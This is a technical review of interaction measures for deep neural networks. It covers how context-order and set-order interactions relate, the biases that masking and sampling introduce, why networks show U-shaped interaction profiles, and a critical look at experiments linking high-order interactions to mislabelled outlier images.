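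The two criteria suit the study of atypical images better than the conditions they replace. In 2024, Ren, Gao and colleagues assumed that a network has no interactions above some set order, that V(k) rises, and that it does not drop too steeply as patches disappear. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) still uses these conditions. The first condition rules out very complex interactions by assumption, but researchers want to find out whether atypical images produce them.

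### How context order and set order are related

The matching formula also connects the two measures. Δv(S,i,j) combines four scores, and one can replace each of them with a sum of set interactions. Any set that lacks patch i or patch j then appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign and drops out. What remains is

Δv(S,i,j) = Σ over all T ⊆ S of H(T∪{i,j})

The pairwise interaction is the mean of this quantity over all contexts of size m, so the weight of each set T is the probability that a random context of that size contains it:

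I^(m)(i,j) = Σ over all T ⊆ N∖{i,j} of [ C(m,|T|) / C(n−2,|T|) ] × H(T∪{i,j})

*Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021), an earlier version of the work by Deng and colleagues, links the same two measures by proving that the pairwise interaction is a weighted sum of the set interactions that contain both patches. At m = 0, only the pair's own set interaction counts. At m = n − 2, every weight is 1, so set interactions of all sizes count equally. To isolate one size, Zhang, Chen and colleagues proposed a "purified" pairwise measure in their technical note, which counts only set interactions among the pair and exactly m other patches.

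The three four-patch functions show how far apart the two meanings of "order" can be.

| The score is 1 when | Context orders at which patches 1 and 2 interact | Nonzero set interactions |
|---|---|---|
| patches 1 and 2 are both visible | 0, 1 and 2 | one, of set order 2 |
| all four patches are visible | 2 only | one, of set order 4 |
| at least one patch is visible | 0 only | fifteen, of set orders 1 to 4, or a single OR interaction of set order 4 |

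The simple pair has a full-strength interaction at the highest context order, although its set order is only 2. The two measures differ even more for redundant evidence, which produces an interaction of the lowest possible context order but, in an AND-OR model, one of the highest possible set order. Two papers that both report "more high-order interactions" for some group of images may therefore agree or disagree, depending on which measure each uses. *Discovering the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also includes the pair itself in the context order, so its order m + 2 is order m elsewhere.

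The formula also constrains how interaction strength can change with context order, because the weight of a set never decreases as m grows. If all the set interactions that contain a given pair had the same sign, the pair's interaction could never weaken as more of the image appeared. So wherever interaction strength falls as the context grows, some pairs must have set interactions of opposite signs that partly cancel.

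### Estimating interactions from a limited number of masked images

Computing all the pairwise interactions of a finely divided image is infeasible. *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* used a typical sampling scheme, with 50 images each divided into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. For each image, it sampled 200 pairs of patches at most two patches apart, and 100 contexts for each pair. Each value of Δv needs four scores, so a single context order takes about 80,000 runs of the network per image. The sample covers less than 1 per cent of the pairs and none that are far apart.

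Sampling also inflates interaction strength. Suppose a pair's true interaction at some order is zero, but Δv varies between contexts with a standard deviation of σ. The mean over 100 sampled contexts will rarely be exactly zero, and its absolute value will average about 0.08σ. This error is absent at the lowest and highest orders, where each pair has only one possible context. If Δv varies more between contexts for one group of images than for another, sampling alone can make the first group's interactions look stronger at the orders in between.

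Computing set interactions among n patches requires the network's scores for all 2^n masked versions, which limits studies to about ten patches. Zhang, Ren and Lou divided an early layer, rather than the image, into a grid of 25 blocks. Using all 25 would have required more than 33 million runs per image, so they selected the ten with the highest average activation. They masked these ten in every combination and left the other 15 visible.

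This design changes what the order of a set means. When the background stays visible, the measured interaction of a set is the sum of its own interaction and those of all larger sets that add only background blocks. A pattern of two selected blocks and five background blocks is therefore measured as an interaction of order 2. Selecting blocks by activation can also miss the features that matter in atypical images. A scratch in one corner may identify a mislabelled photograph, but that corner may not be among the ten strongest blocks. Its contribution then becomes part of the starting score v(∅) and never appears as an interaction.

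Small irregularities in the output affect H(S) more as the set grows, because H(S) adds and subtracts 2^|S| scores. If each score contains independent random noise, the noise in H(S) has a standard deviation twice as large as the noise in a single score for a pair of patches, and 32 times as large for a set of ten. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) warns of the same problem. Ren, Gao and colleagues reduce it by adjusting each score by up to 4 per cent of the difference between the scores for the complete and the fully masked input, but this may also remove weak interactions that are real. With this method, a faint high-order effect on an atypical image is hard to tell from noise.

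### Masked images are unusual inputs themselves

Both measures rely on images with missing patches, and a photograph that is mostly grey squares resembles nothing in an ordinary training set. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes how this affects methods that hide parts of an input to measure their importance, including popular ones based on the Shapley value. In one example, a network correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan, but masking irrelevant regions changes its prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. The errors lean consistently towards one class, and the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is missing. The paper also cites earlier work in which small changes to the masking procedure gave very different explanations.

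How much this distorts interactions depends on the form of the bias. Suppose masking shifts the score by an amount g(k) that depends only on the number k of visible patches. Every pairwise interaction of context order m then changes by g(m+2) − 2g(m+1) + g(m). This change is zero if the shift is proportional to the number of hidden patches, but a shift that sets in suddenly creates spurious interactions between all pairs. Comparing typical and atypical images at the same context order removes the error if g is the same for both groups, but g may differ. Predictions for masked images drift towards particular classes, so the shift depends on which label v scores, and the two groups can have different mixtures of labels.

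Ren, Gao and colleagues defend masking by arguing that real objects are often partly hidden, so a well-trained network should cope with missing patches. This argument is reasonable when a few patches are missing, but less convincing at low context orders, where almost the entire image is blank.

Other researchers try to correct the bias. One option is to retrain the network on masked images, but the resulting network may not treat an outlier as the original did. Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and apply a linear correction to its class scores, fitted separately for each amount of masking. This reduced the bias on most of their medical datasets, often by more than methods that need more computation, and improved the explanations on brain scans. Filling the gaps with the average pixel value, which is close to what interaction studies do, had inconsistent results. Sridhar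 and colleagues tested methods that give each feature one importance value, and it is not clear that the correction suits interactions. The correction is trained to make the network give the same answer for the masked image as for the complete one, whereas interactions consist of changes in the answer when patches are removed.

The baseline value also matters because masking a patch that already has the baseline colour changes nothing, so every interaction involving that patch is zero even if the network relies on the colour. Fog moves many patches towards a uniform grey, so masking may change a foggy photograph less than a clear one. According to Ren, Gao and colleagues, researchers have also chosen baseline values that make the interactions as sparse as possible. This is another way the method can contribute to sparsity.

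For atypical images, it is often unclear which class v should score, because a misclassified bird has both a correct and a predicted label, and a mislabelled bird has both a true and an assigned class. *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* scores the true class, so it measures how patches fail to support the right answer, not how they produce the wrong one. With only two classes, the log-odds of one are the negative of the log-odds of the other, so switching the class reverses the sign of every interaction and changes a purity of 0.8 to 0.2, but leaves the interaction strength the same.

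Normalised strength can hide such differences. In the same study, the profiles of normalised strength looked similar for four networks, with high values at both ends, but the signed interactions followed different trends. Counts of salient interactions have a related problem because they depend on the threshold. Zhang, Ren and Lou apply one threshold to all inputs of a model, whereas Ren, Gao and colleagues set it at 5 per cent of the strongest interaction in each input. If every interaction on an atypical image is half as large as on a typical one, the first rule may give a lower count for the atypical image, but the second will give the same count for both.

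## The usual profile across orders and how training can shift it

We need to know what interactions look like on ordinary images before we can tell whether those on an atypical image are unusual. In a December 2025 study, Deng and colleagues found a similar U-shaped pattern in more than twenty kinds of network. Normalised interaction strength is usually high when very little of the input is visible (context orders below about 0.1n) or nearly all of it is (above about 0.9n), and low around 0.5n. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, a 2022 conference paper from the same group, had reported this pattern only for convolutional networks and small networks for tabular data.

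| Kind of network | Architectures | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters | AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet, ResNet-18, -20, -50 and -56 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, ImageNet |
| Vision transformers, which combine patches through a mechanism called attention | ViT, DeiT, PVT, TNT, Swin | Tiny ImageNet, ImageNet |
| Classifiers of three-dimensional shapes | DGCNN, GCNN, PointConv, PointNet, PointNet++ | ModelNet10, ShapeNet |
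| Language transformers | BERT, DistilBERT, XLNet, ALBERT | SST-2, AG News, CoLA |
| Plain layered networks for tables of numbers | networks with 5 and 8 layers | census incomes, detection of television commercials |

The pattern appears early in training, by the tenth pass through the data, and then changes little. It is also fairly robust to measurement details. In the 2022 study, repeated estimates from fresh samples of patch pairs and contexts differed by less than 10 per cent on average. The shape was the same when each image's values were divided by that image's mean, which keeps images with large interactions from dominating. Sampling too few contexts inflates the measured strength at middle orders, so the true dip is probably deeper than measured.

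The image results in the 2022 study came from 50 correctly classified images per dataset, so they show what is usual for images that a network gets right. The two ends of the U can also differ in height. High-order interactions were stronger on the tabular data than on images, possibly because the tabular tasks depend more on combinations of many variables.

Other groups have found similar profiles, as in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*. In *MogaNet*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with 196 patches per image, and found that existing designs favoured interactions of very low or very high order. They used the code that Deng's group had released, so they tested the finding on other networks but did not check the measurement.

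Strong high-order interactions are therefore normal and don't by themselves mark an image as atypical. Comparing an atypical image with typical ones is useful when the order and the network are the same.

### Why the middle orders are weak

Deng and colleagues explain the dip by how training adjusts a network's parameters. Each training step on an image moves the parameters along the gradient of the score v(N), the direction in which the score changes fastest. By the efficiency property, v(N) includes every interaction I^(m)(i,j), multiplied by the weight w(m) = (n − 1 − m) / [n(n − 1)]. The gradient of v(N) therefore includes the gradient of each interaction, multiplied by the same w(m).

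I^(m)(i,j) is the mean of Δv over C(n−2, m) contexts, so its gradient is the mean of C(n−2, m) separate gradients. Suppose that these are independent, average zero and all have the same variance σ² in each coordinate. They then largely cancel, and their mean has a variance of only σ²/C(n−2, m). Multiplying its typical size by the weight gives the learning strength of order m:

F(m) ∝ (n − m − 1) / [ n(n − 1) ] × 1 / √C(n−2, m)

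For an image with ten patches, the values relative to order 0 are:

| Order m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of contexts | 1 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 70 | 56 | 28 | 8 | 1 |
| F(m) / F(0) | 1 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

At orders 0 and 8 there is only one context, so nothing cancels. Order 8 is still nine times weaker than order 0 because its weight in the score is smaller. The theorem assumes that the gradient has the same variance in every context. The middle orders are therefore weak because more gradients average out, not because of the large gradient variance that Deng and colleagues cite in their summary.

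The formula does not fit real images if n is the actual number of patches. With 256 patches, the predicted learning strength is about 10⁻³⁸ of its order-0 value at the middle order and 1/255 of that value at the highest order. The measured curves are far flatter. Deng and colleagues therefore replace n with a much smaller n′, arguing that a network's internal features are redundant and have fewer effective dimensions than the image has patches. The resulting curves match the measurements well, but Deng and colleagues chose n′ for the simulation and did not measure it separately, so the match is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks.

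The 2022 study tested the zero-mean assumption on a ResNet-18, using gradients for the first layer's parameters. It projected these gradients onto their five main directions of variation and calculated the mean and standard deviation along each. The means were close to zero. After 40 passes through the data, the largest was 0.08, along a direction where the standard deviation was 0.98.

The spread was not constant, however. Along the main direction, the standard deviation rose from 0.40 with 5 per cent of the patches visible to 0.87 with 50 per cent and 1.55 with 95 per cent. The paper calls these differences negligible beside the effect of C(n−2, m). That is true for 256 patches, but not for a small n′. With n′ = 10, a fourfold increase in spread would raise the prediction for the highest order from 0.11 to about 0.4.

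The proof also requires gradients from different contexts to be independent, which the test did not check. Independence is unlikely, because two random halves of an image share about half their patches. If each pair of gradients had a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation of their mean would not fall below 0.1σ, however many contexts there were. Such correlation would flatten the curve, and the small n′ may be compensating for it.

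A more basic difficulty is that averaging can produce a U-shaped profile without any learning. If every masked version of a ten-patch image were given an independent random score, I^(m) would be a mean over C(8, m) contexts. Effects of opposite sign would cancel, so its typical size at order 4 would be about 12 per cent of its size at orders 0 and 8.

Disentanglement falls when effects cancel in this way. Cheng and colleagues found lower disentanglement at middle orders than at low orders in ResNets with standard filters, so at least part of the dip in those networks comes from cancellation. A network may respond strongly to two patches in a half-visible image, but in ways that depend on which half is visible.

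### Architecture and pre-training also change the profile

*Discovering the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks* attributes part of the profile to inductive bias, the assumptions built into a network's design, so the number of contexts may not fully explain the dip. Convolutional networks, for example, have small filters, which favour local patterns. One graph network in the study connects each point to its eight nearest neighbours, and it hardly learned interactions of any order other than eight (six by the definition used here).

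Cheng and colleagues varied the design of ResNets and found that networks with larger filters or more channels per layer often had weaker interactions and higher disentanglement. They interpret this as a shift from many generic interactions towards a few that consistently favour one class. With very large filters (7 by 7 or 11 by 11), higher-order interactions became more disentangled than low-order ones, the reverse of the pattern with standard filters.

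Li, Wang and their co-authors designed MogaNet to strengthen middle-order interactions. It runs filters with different ranges in parallel and uses gates to control how much of their output passes on. Its profile was stronger in the middle orders than those of comparable convolutional networks. The design relies on longer-range filters to produce higher-order interactions, although context order does not depend on the distance between patches. MogaNet was also more accurate than many networks of similar size, but it differs from them in several ways, so the middle orders may not be the reason.

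Pre-training can have a similar effect without any change of architecture. In masked image modelling, a network first learns to reconstruct images with many of their patches hidden, often 60 or 70 per cent, and then learns to classify. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared networks with and without this pre-training on 100 ImageNet classes. Pre-training strengthened interactions of orders between about 0.05n and 0.5n in a small vision transformer, and between 0.1n and 0.55n in a ResNet-50. The pre-trained networks also classified images with hidden patches better.

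These results suggest another reason for the usual dip. Ordinary networks are rarely trained on half-masked images, and may respond to them erratically for that reason alone. Two networks with the same accuracy could then have different profiles because only one was trained on images with missing patches.

### What the orders look like in images

For a given pair of image patches, Cheng and colleagues visualised which other patches contributed most to the interaction between them. At low orders, these patches mainly showed local edges, colours and textures. At middle orders, they showed larger pieces of texture or shape, such as the frame of a bicycle. High orders mainly reflected patterns that extend over most of the image.

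To find examples, they divided the average size of the interactions at order 0.9n in each ImageNet validation image by the difference in score between the complete and the fully masked image. They also used a texture-biased network and a shape-biased network to judge which kind of information identified each image.

| | Weak interactions at order 0.9n | Strong interactions at order 0.9n |
|---|---|---|
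| Mainly shape | mountain bikes, rocking chairs | hourglasses, irons |
| Mainly texture | rape blossoms, stone walls | red-breasted mergansers, black grouse |

A few patches of yellow flowers are enough to recognise a rapeseed field, so a network gains little from combining them with the rest of the picture. To recognise a merganser, a diving duck, the network uses the bird and the water behind it together, and removing either hurts the classification. Hourglasses have strong high-order interactions because they are rigid and look much alike, so their whole outline is a reliable feature.

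The hourglasses' high-order interactions come from a shape that many training images share, whereas a memorised outlier's would come from details that no other image shares. The measure gives similar results in both cases, which makes atypical images harder to interpret. It can also be misleading when a network scores an image almost the same as a blank one, because dividing by the small difference in score makes ordinary interactions look large.

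The bird-head experiment is more direct evidence because it changed the task while using similar pictures. Cheng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 models several times from different random starting parameters, and the results varied little. The networks that had to tell whole heads from partial ones had stronger high-order interactions, and this difference is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

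But a network can recognise a whole head without using the whole image, and even a pattern of ten patches out of 1,024 produces interactions that look high-order. The experiment shows that a task that requires every part of an object strengthens high-order interactions, even if the object is small.

High-order interactions also describe what happens when a few patches disappear. Let d(i) be the fall in the score when patch i is removed from the complete image, and d(i,j) the fall when both patches are removed. At the highest order,

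I^(n−2)(i,j) = d(i) + d(j) − d(i,j)

Suppose that removing either of two patches from an hourglass breaks its outline and lowers the log-odds by 3, while removing both lowers them by 4. The interaction is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. If two patches are interchangeable, removing either one may lower the log-odds by only 0.1 and removing both may lower them by 2, so the interaction is 0.1 + 0.1 − 2 = −1.8. Cheng and colleagues call high-order interactions simple in this sense, and they think this simplicity helps explain why networks learn more of them than of middle-order ones.

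The 2022 study goes further and argues from the U-shaped profile that networks and people must use different visual patterns, since people learn little from the first few patches or the last few, but a lot from those in between. However, interaction strength does not measure how much a network learns from additional patches. If every patch added the same amount to the score, the network would gain evidence steadily, yet all its interactions would be zero. Testing the claim would require comparing how accuracy changes in people and networks as the same patches are revealed.

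In two further experiments on textures, Cheng and colleagues began with photographs of 11 materials and merged images of two or three materials to create more classes, for a total of 66 and then 231. Networks trained on more classes had relatively weaker middle-order interactions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that finer distinctions leave fewer useful medium-sized combinations. Because the values were normalised, stronger interactions at other orders could have produced the same result.

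They also added noise to the training images and found that this changed the profiles of texture classifiers more than those of object classifiers. They take this to mean that a network can encode a texture either as many small repeated details or as a few larger pieces, but has fewer ways to encode a shape. The two groups of networks learned from entirely different datasets, though, so something other than texture and shape may explain the difference.

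### Losses that encourage or suppress chosen orders

The effects of architecture and pre-training are hard to control, so Deng and colleagues designed additional training losses that target a range of orders. These compare a network's scores at two levels of masking. As before, V(k) is the mean score with k randomly chosen patches visible. Applying the efficiency property to subsets of the image gives

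V(k) = v(∅) + k × (mean effect of a single patch) + Σ from m = 0 to k − 2 of (k − 1 − m) × Average(m)

The single-patch effects grow in proportion to k. One can therefore remove them by rescaling the score at the heavier level of masking, with a share r₁ of the patches visible, and subtracting it from the score at the lighter level, with a larger share r₂ visible:

Δu(r₁, r₂) = V(r₂n) − (r₂/r₁) × V(r₁n)

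The only terms left are interactions and a multiple of v(∅). For 100 patches with r₁ = 0.3 and r₂ = 0.7, the weight on the average interaction rises from 1.3 at order 0 to 40 at order 29, then falls to 1 at order 68. Above order 68 the weight is zero, because neither masked image contains enough patches.

The difference thus excludes orders above the target range but not those below it. In this example, orders below 30 have about 44 per cent of the total weight. In general, the share of weight below the range is roughly r₁/r₂, or about two thirds for a target of 0.6n to 0.9n.

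The encouraging loss, L⁺, uses the value of Δu for each class as a class score and trains the network to choose the correct label from these scores. The suppressing loss, L⁻, trains the network to make the probabilities from these scores as equal as possible, so that they contain little information about the class. Both are added to the usual classification loss, with adjustable weights. Each training step uses randomly sampled masks instead of the full averages, and training takes about three times as long.

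The losses control the intended orders better than the weights would lead one to expect. AlexNet models trained to encourage orders from 0.2n to 0.5n, 0.3n to 0.7n or 0.6n to 0.9n each had higher normalised strength in the intended range. Suppressing orders up to 0.2n or 0.5n reduced strength there, and increasing the weight of either loss made its effect larger. Encouraging two separate ranges at once produced a profile with two peaks. Because the strengths are normalised, some of the rise outside a suppressed range follows automatically from the reduction within it.

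With these losses, Deng and colleagues trained three kinds of network to compare with normal ones, including on test performance. The losses suppress orders above 0.7n in "low-order" networks, encourage orders from 0.3n to 0.7n in "middle-order" networks, and suppress orders up to 0.5n in "high-order" networks. For the high-order networks r₁ is zero, so the formula for Δu would divide by zero, and Deng and colleagues use V(0.5n) − v(∅) instead. Because this difference still includes the effects of single patches, high-order networks learn to extract as little as possible from a half-masked image, whether from interactions or from separate patches.

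The main evidence that high-order networks rely more on the overall structure of an object comes from a test by Deng and colleagues. They masked random patches of some images, which breaks up the layout, and only the edges of others, which leaves the centre intact. High-order networks did much better on the edge-masked images than on the randomly masked ones, while low-order networks did about equally well on both or better on the randomly masked ones.

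Deng and colleagues conclude that high-order interactions encode global structure. But the suppressing loss had trained the high-order networks to be uninformative on randomly masked images, so they would probably have done badly on those images even if high-order interactions did not encode this structure. A further test could rearrange the parts of complete images, which would disrupt the structure without the kind of masking that the loss penalised.

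## Outliers made by giving images random labels

In 2021, Cheng and colleagues compared outliers with normal images in the same networks, one context order at a time. There is no standard way to decide which images in a dataset are outliers, so they created some. They chose training images at random, added Gaussian noise to the pixels and replaced each chosen image's label with a random one.

The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 50, 100, 200 or 300 images in Tiny ImageNet. In Caltech 101, a smaller collection of photographs of objects, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 30, 60 or 90 images. They call the noise negligible, although noise of 0.1 is visible as grain on the usual scale, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They trained ResNet-18 networks on the seven resulting datasets.

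At nine orders between 0.05n and 0.95n, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average interaction on normal images from the average interaction on outliers, and did the same for purity. Both differences were positive above 0.8n, a range that includes only two of the nine orders, 0.9n and 0.95n. On a grid of 1,024 patches, these correspond to hiding about 100 and 50 patches. Cheng and colleagues conclude that classifying outliers depends mainly on high-order interactions, and make no claim about lower orders.

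Cheng and colleagues assume that a network with high accuracy has memorised the outliers, but overall accuracy is weak evidence of this when outliers are so few. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images, so a network trained on all of them could reach 99.7 per cent accuracy without fitting any of the 300 outliers. Accuracy on the outliers alone would show whether the network had memorised them, but their account of the experiment does not include it.

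The paper mentions two supporting tests in a sentence each. The first used an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word, trained to classify film reviews in the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. Outliers again relied on high-order interactions, so the effect is not limited to images or convolutional networks. However, sentences are short, and in a 20-word sentence a context order above 0.8n leaves at most one word hidden besides the pair.

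In the second test, networks that sorted objects into more categories had more high-order interactions. Cheng and colleagues reason that more categories bring more hard samples, which resemble outliers. But more categories also require finer distinctions on every image, so this test is weak evidence about outliers. The same study found that classifying a picture's style, which is unrelated to mislabelling, takes more large-scale interactions than classifying objects.

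### What a larger value at high orders means

Cheng and colleagues report only the differences between outliers and normal images, so a positive difference does not show that patches reinforce each other in outliers. Normal images often contain redundant evidence, which makes interactions negative, so the average could be, for example, −0.01 for outliers and −0.03 for normal images. Purity could likewise be higher for outliers than for normal images and still be below one half.

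The two measures are not independent, but they are prone to different errors. The average interaction grows with the overall size of the score, so a group of images with larger scores can have a larger average at every order. Purity is a ratio, so it does not have this problem. Sampling too few contexts inflates the interaction strength in the denominator of purity and pushes purity towards one half, but it does not bias the average. Because the measures agree, either error is a less likely explanation of the result.

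The interpretation also requires v(S) to be the score for the randomly assigned label, but Cheng and colleagues describe it only as the network's output.

The measurements support the claim that high-order interactions favour the network's answer more on outliers than on normal images, but they do not establish that outliers depend *mainly* on these interactions. By the efficiency property, orders above 0.8n have about 4 per cent of the total weight in the score. To contribute as much as all the lower orders combined, these high-order interactions would have to be about 24 times as large on average. This could be true of a memorised image, but testing it requires the weighted values for outliers.

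### Why a random label might need most of the image

Cheng and colleagues' one-sentence explanation is that the network must memorise features specific to an outlier to classify it, which requires many pixels to work together. If a bird is labelled "truck", a network that treated a beak as evidence for "truck" would raise its loss on hundreds of correctly labelled birds. Using a combination of pixels that occurs only in the mislabelled photograph would not raise the loss on other images, and larger combinations are less likely to recur elsewhere.

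Some evidence suggests that an image's true class still influences how a network represents it. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) cites a finding that networks that memorise shuffled labels can retain information in their internal layers that helps predict the true labels. For example, a network may represent a picture as bird-like but still classify it as a truck.

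It is less clear that the network has to learn a new combination of patches. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) trained networks on true labels, then shuffled some of the labels and tried to recover the shuffled ones from the networks' internal features. This worked well for AlexNet models trained on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and less well for simpler networks trained on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. So some networks already distinguish individual training images well enough to support arbitrary labels. The experiment does not show whether the features that allow this depend on the whole image or on a few patches.

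A combination unique to one photograph can also be small. In the table's invented example, a mislabelled bird has a distinctive pattern of ten patches, about 1 per cent of the image. The pattern adds 13 to the log-odds of "truck" when all ten patches are visible, while the rest of the bird gradually lowers them by 3. The second row is for an ordinary truck, which the network recognises from any one of five patches. Each value is the mean log-odds of "truck" over random masks.

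| Share of the image visible | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird labelled "truck" | −5 | −5.3 | −6.5 | −3.2 | −0.1 | 5 |
| Ordinary truck | −5 | −0.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |

Both images end with the same score, a probability of about 99 per cent. The mislabelled bird's score rises faster and faster as the last patches return, while the truck's has already levelled off. The average interaction measures this change in slope, so it is higher for the outlier at 0.9n and 0.95n, as in the experiment. Yet the network in the example ignores almost all of the background when it recognises the outlier.

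One could distinguish the two explanations by masking a real outlier many times, hiding a different 5 per cent of the image each time. If the label depends on ten patches, about 60 per cent of the masks will miss all ten and leave the score nearly unchanged, and the rest will remove the match. If the label depends on the whole image, almost every mask should lower the score by a similar amount. The average interaction doesn't show how the score varies between masks, because it depends only on the mean score at each level of masking.

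In this example, at an order of 0.05n, the patches of the bird hardly interact, but those of the truck have negative interactions because any one of the five is enough. The difference between outlier and normal image is therefore positive at low orders too, even though the memorised pattern has almost no effect there. The sign of the difference at low orders thus does not show whether the network has memorised small patterns.

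### How much of the result follows from the design

The set-up alone makes a difference of this kind likely, although no experiment has tested this arithmetic argument. A network that has fitted an outlier gives the random label a high score for the complete image. When half the patches are hidden, the image no longer matches the one in training and what remains looks like the true class, so the score for the random label should be low.

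The mislabelled bird's average interaction must be positive at some orders, because its score at half visibility is −6.5 in the table, below the midpoint of 0 between its scores for the fully masked and complete images. If the average interaction were zero or negative at every order, the curve of the mean score would never bend upwards, and the score at half visibility would be at or above the midpoint. The same reasoning applies to any fitted outlier whose half-masked score is below the midpoint, however the network memorised it.

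The arithmetic doesn't determine at which orders the positive interactions occur, so their position above 0.8n is more informative. But any pattern of three or more patches that must all be visible produces its strongest pairwise interactions at the highest orders. The result is mainly evidence against the idea that a network can recognise a memorised image from any of several separate cues. If it could, the score would level off before the image was complete, as it does for the truck.

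A better control would give the same bird photographs random labels in one network's training set and their true labels in another's. Any difference in interactions would then come from the labels, not from the choice of images. A second control could train a network on partly masked copies of the outliers, each with its random label. The network would still have to memorise the labels. If the difference at high orders disappeared, this would show that it depends on how much of each image appears in the training data, and not on memorisation alone.

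### Separating the noise from the wrong label

Every outlier in the main experiment had both noise and a random label, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The network could memorise each outlier's noise pattern, which no other image shares. It could also use the presence of noise, which only the outliers have, as a sign that the usual features are unreliable. Masking a patch removes its noise along with its content, so either use of the noise could appear as an interaction between patches.

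Noise alone changed the profiles of the texture and object classifiers that Cheng and colleagues trained with correct labels and noise of 0.1 or 0.15. But they added noise to every training image and reported only the absolute size of the changes, not whether high-order interactions became stronger. Separating the effect of noise from that of random labels would require a training set that includes both images with noise and correct labels and images with random labels and no noise.

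In an earlier study of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, Zhang and colleagues from the same group used wrong labels without noise. They gave random incorrect labels to 5 per cent of the training images and trained each network until its training loss was almost zero. Interactions were stronger on the mislabelled images than on the others by about 68 per cent for handwritten digits, 81 per cent for photographs of faces and 12 per cent for Tiny ImageNet. Wrong labels are therefore enough to strengthen interactions, though the effect was smallest on Tiny ImageNet, the dataset both studies used.

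These figures combine all context orders. In other networks in the dropout study, low orders accounted for most of the interaction strength, so the increase on mislabelled images could have come from low-order interactions. The study's comparison of mislabelled and ordinary images therefore does not show that high-order interactions cause overfitting, although Cheng and colleagues cite the study as evidence that they do.

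The group later measured set interactions in AlexNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-11 networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the labels wrong (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, 2023). Networks with more wrong labels usually had stronger interactions of high set order. They also took longer to settle on their final low-order interactions. Added noise cannot explain these results, but they are averages over all kinds of training image. With 5 per cent of the labels wrong, about 95 per cent of the images in the average have correct labels, and the wrong labels may also have changed how the network processes normal images.

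Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020) provide independent evidence in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*. They generated 1,500 examples with 25 random numbers each and trained small networks to predict another random number, so there was no real pattern to learn. They then measured how much of the variation in each network's output came from single variables and how much from combinations of variables. The networks learned spurious interactions, and dropout reduced the high-order ones most.

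Lengerich and colleagues point out that there are many more large combinations of variables than small ones. Among 25 variables there are 300 pairs and 2,300 triples, so a flexible network has more ways to fit an arbitrary target with triples. This supports the link between fitting arbitrary targets and complex interactions, with a different measure and different data. However, every example in the experiment had an arbitrary target, so it could not compare outliers with normal examples. Its high-order interactions also involve only a few variables, far fewer than the 0.8n in the image experiment.

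### Rare images with correct labels

The proposed mechanism requires a conflict between an image's familiar features and its label. A bird in a rare pose may have no such conflict, so its score for "bird" could level off early, as for a typical image. The airplane that resembles a ship is more like a mislabelled image, because its most obvious features are typical of another class. If the mechanism is right, high-order interactions should increase as this conflict gets stronger, and rarity alone should matter less.

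Research on memorisation gives some reason to expect similarities between mislabelled and atypical examples. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) cites evidence that networks can't distinguish noisy examples from atypical ones. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) compared the two kinds inside a small ResNet. Atypical examples, though far fewer, contributed about as much in total to the training gradients as typical ones, and the same was true of mislabelled examples. The paper also tested which layers the network needed for these examples by resetting individual layers to their state earlier in training. For both kinds, the memorisation was spread across several layers. But these tests concern the network's parameters, and two images can depend on the same layers through very different combinations of patches.

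Rare images are also harder to study, because a network may classify a rare bird correctly either by memorising the image or by using features that the bird shares with other birds. No general pattern connects an image to a random label, so a network that predicts the label must have memorised it. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) therefore measures training accuracy for wrong labels, but for natural outliers it measures how easily an attacker can tell that an image was in the training set. A similar study of interactions could first select rare images with high memorisation scores, so that both groups contained memorised images.

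The closest test on naturally difficult images is the 2025 study of confusing samples, by the same group that ran the original experiment. Zhang and colleagues selected the images with the highest loss during training, using a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-20 on handwritten digits. These images tended to have many interactions of high set order, while randomly selected other images mostly had low-order ones. But a considerable share of the high-loss images had only a few interactions.

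In the 2025 study, the positive and negative high-order interactions on difficult images largely cancelled, which seems to contradict the outlier experiment, where purity was higher at high orders. The choice of images may explain part of the difference, since high-loss images include some that the network has not fitted well, whereas the outlier experiment was meant to study fitted ones. The measures also differ. At the highest context order, a pairwise interaction is the sum of all the set interactions that contain the pair. Large effects of opposite sign can cancel in this sum and still leave a small positive total for most pairs, which gives a high purity.

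### One architecture and few outliers

The main experiment used the same architecture for all seven image datasets. Varying the number of outliers makes it somewhat less likely that the result is due to chance in one dataset, but the smallest set contained only 30 outliers. Cheng and colleagues describe repeated training runs for the bird heads but not for the outliers. Repetition is especially important for outliers because, according to the survey of memorisation, networks trained on shuffled labels memorise them in different orders, whereas similar architectures learn correctly labelled examples in a fairly consistent order. Two networks might therefore fit the same random label in different ways.

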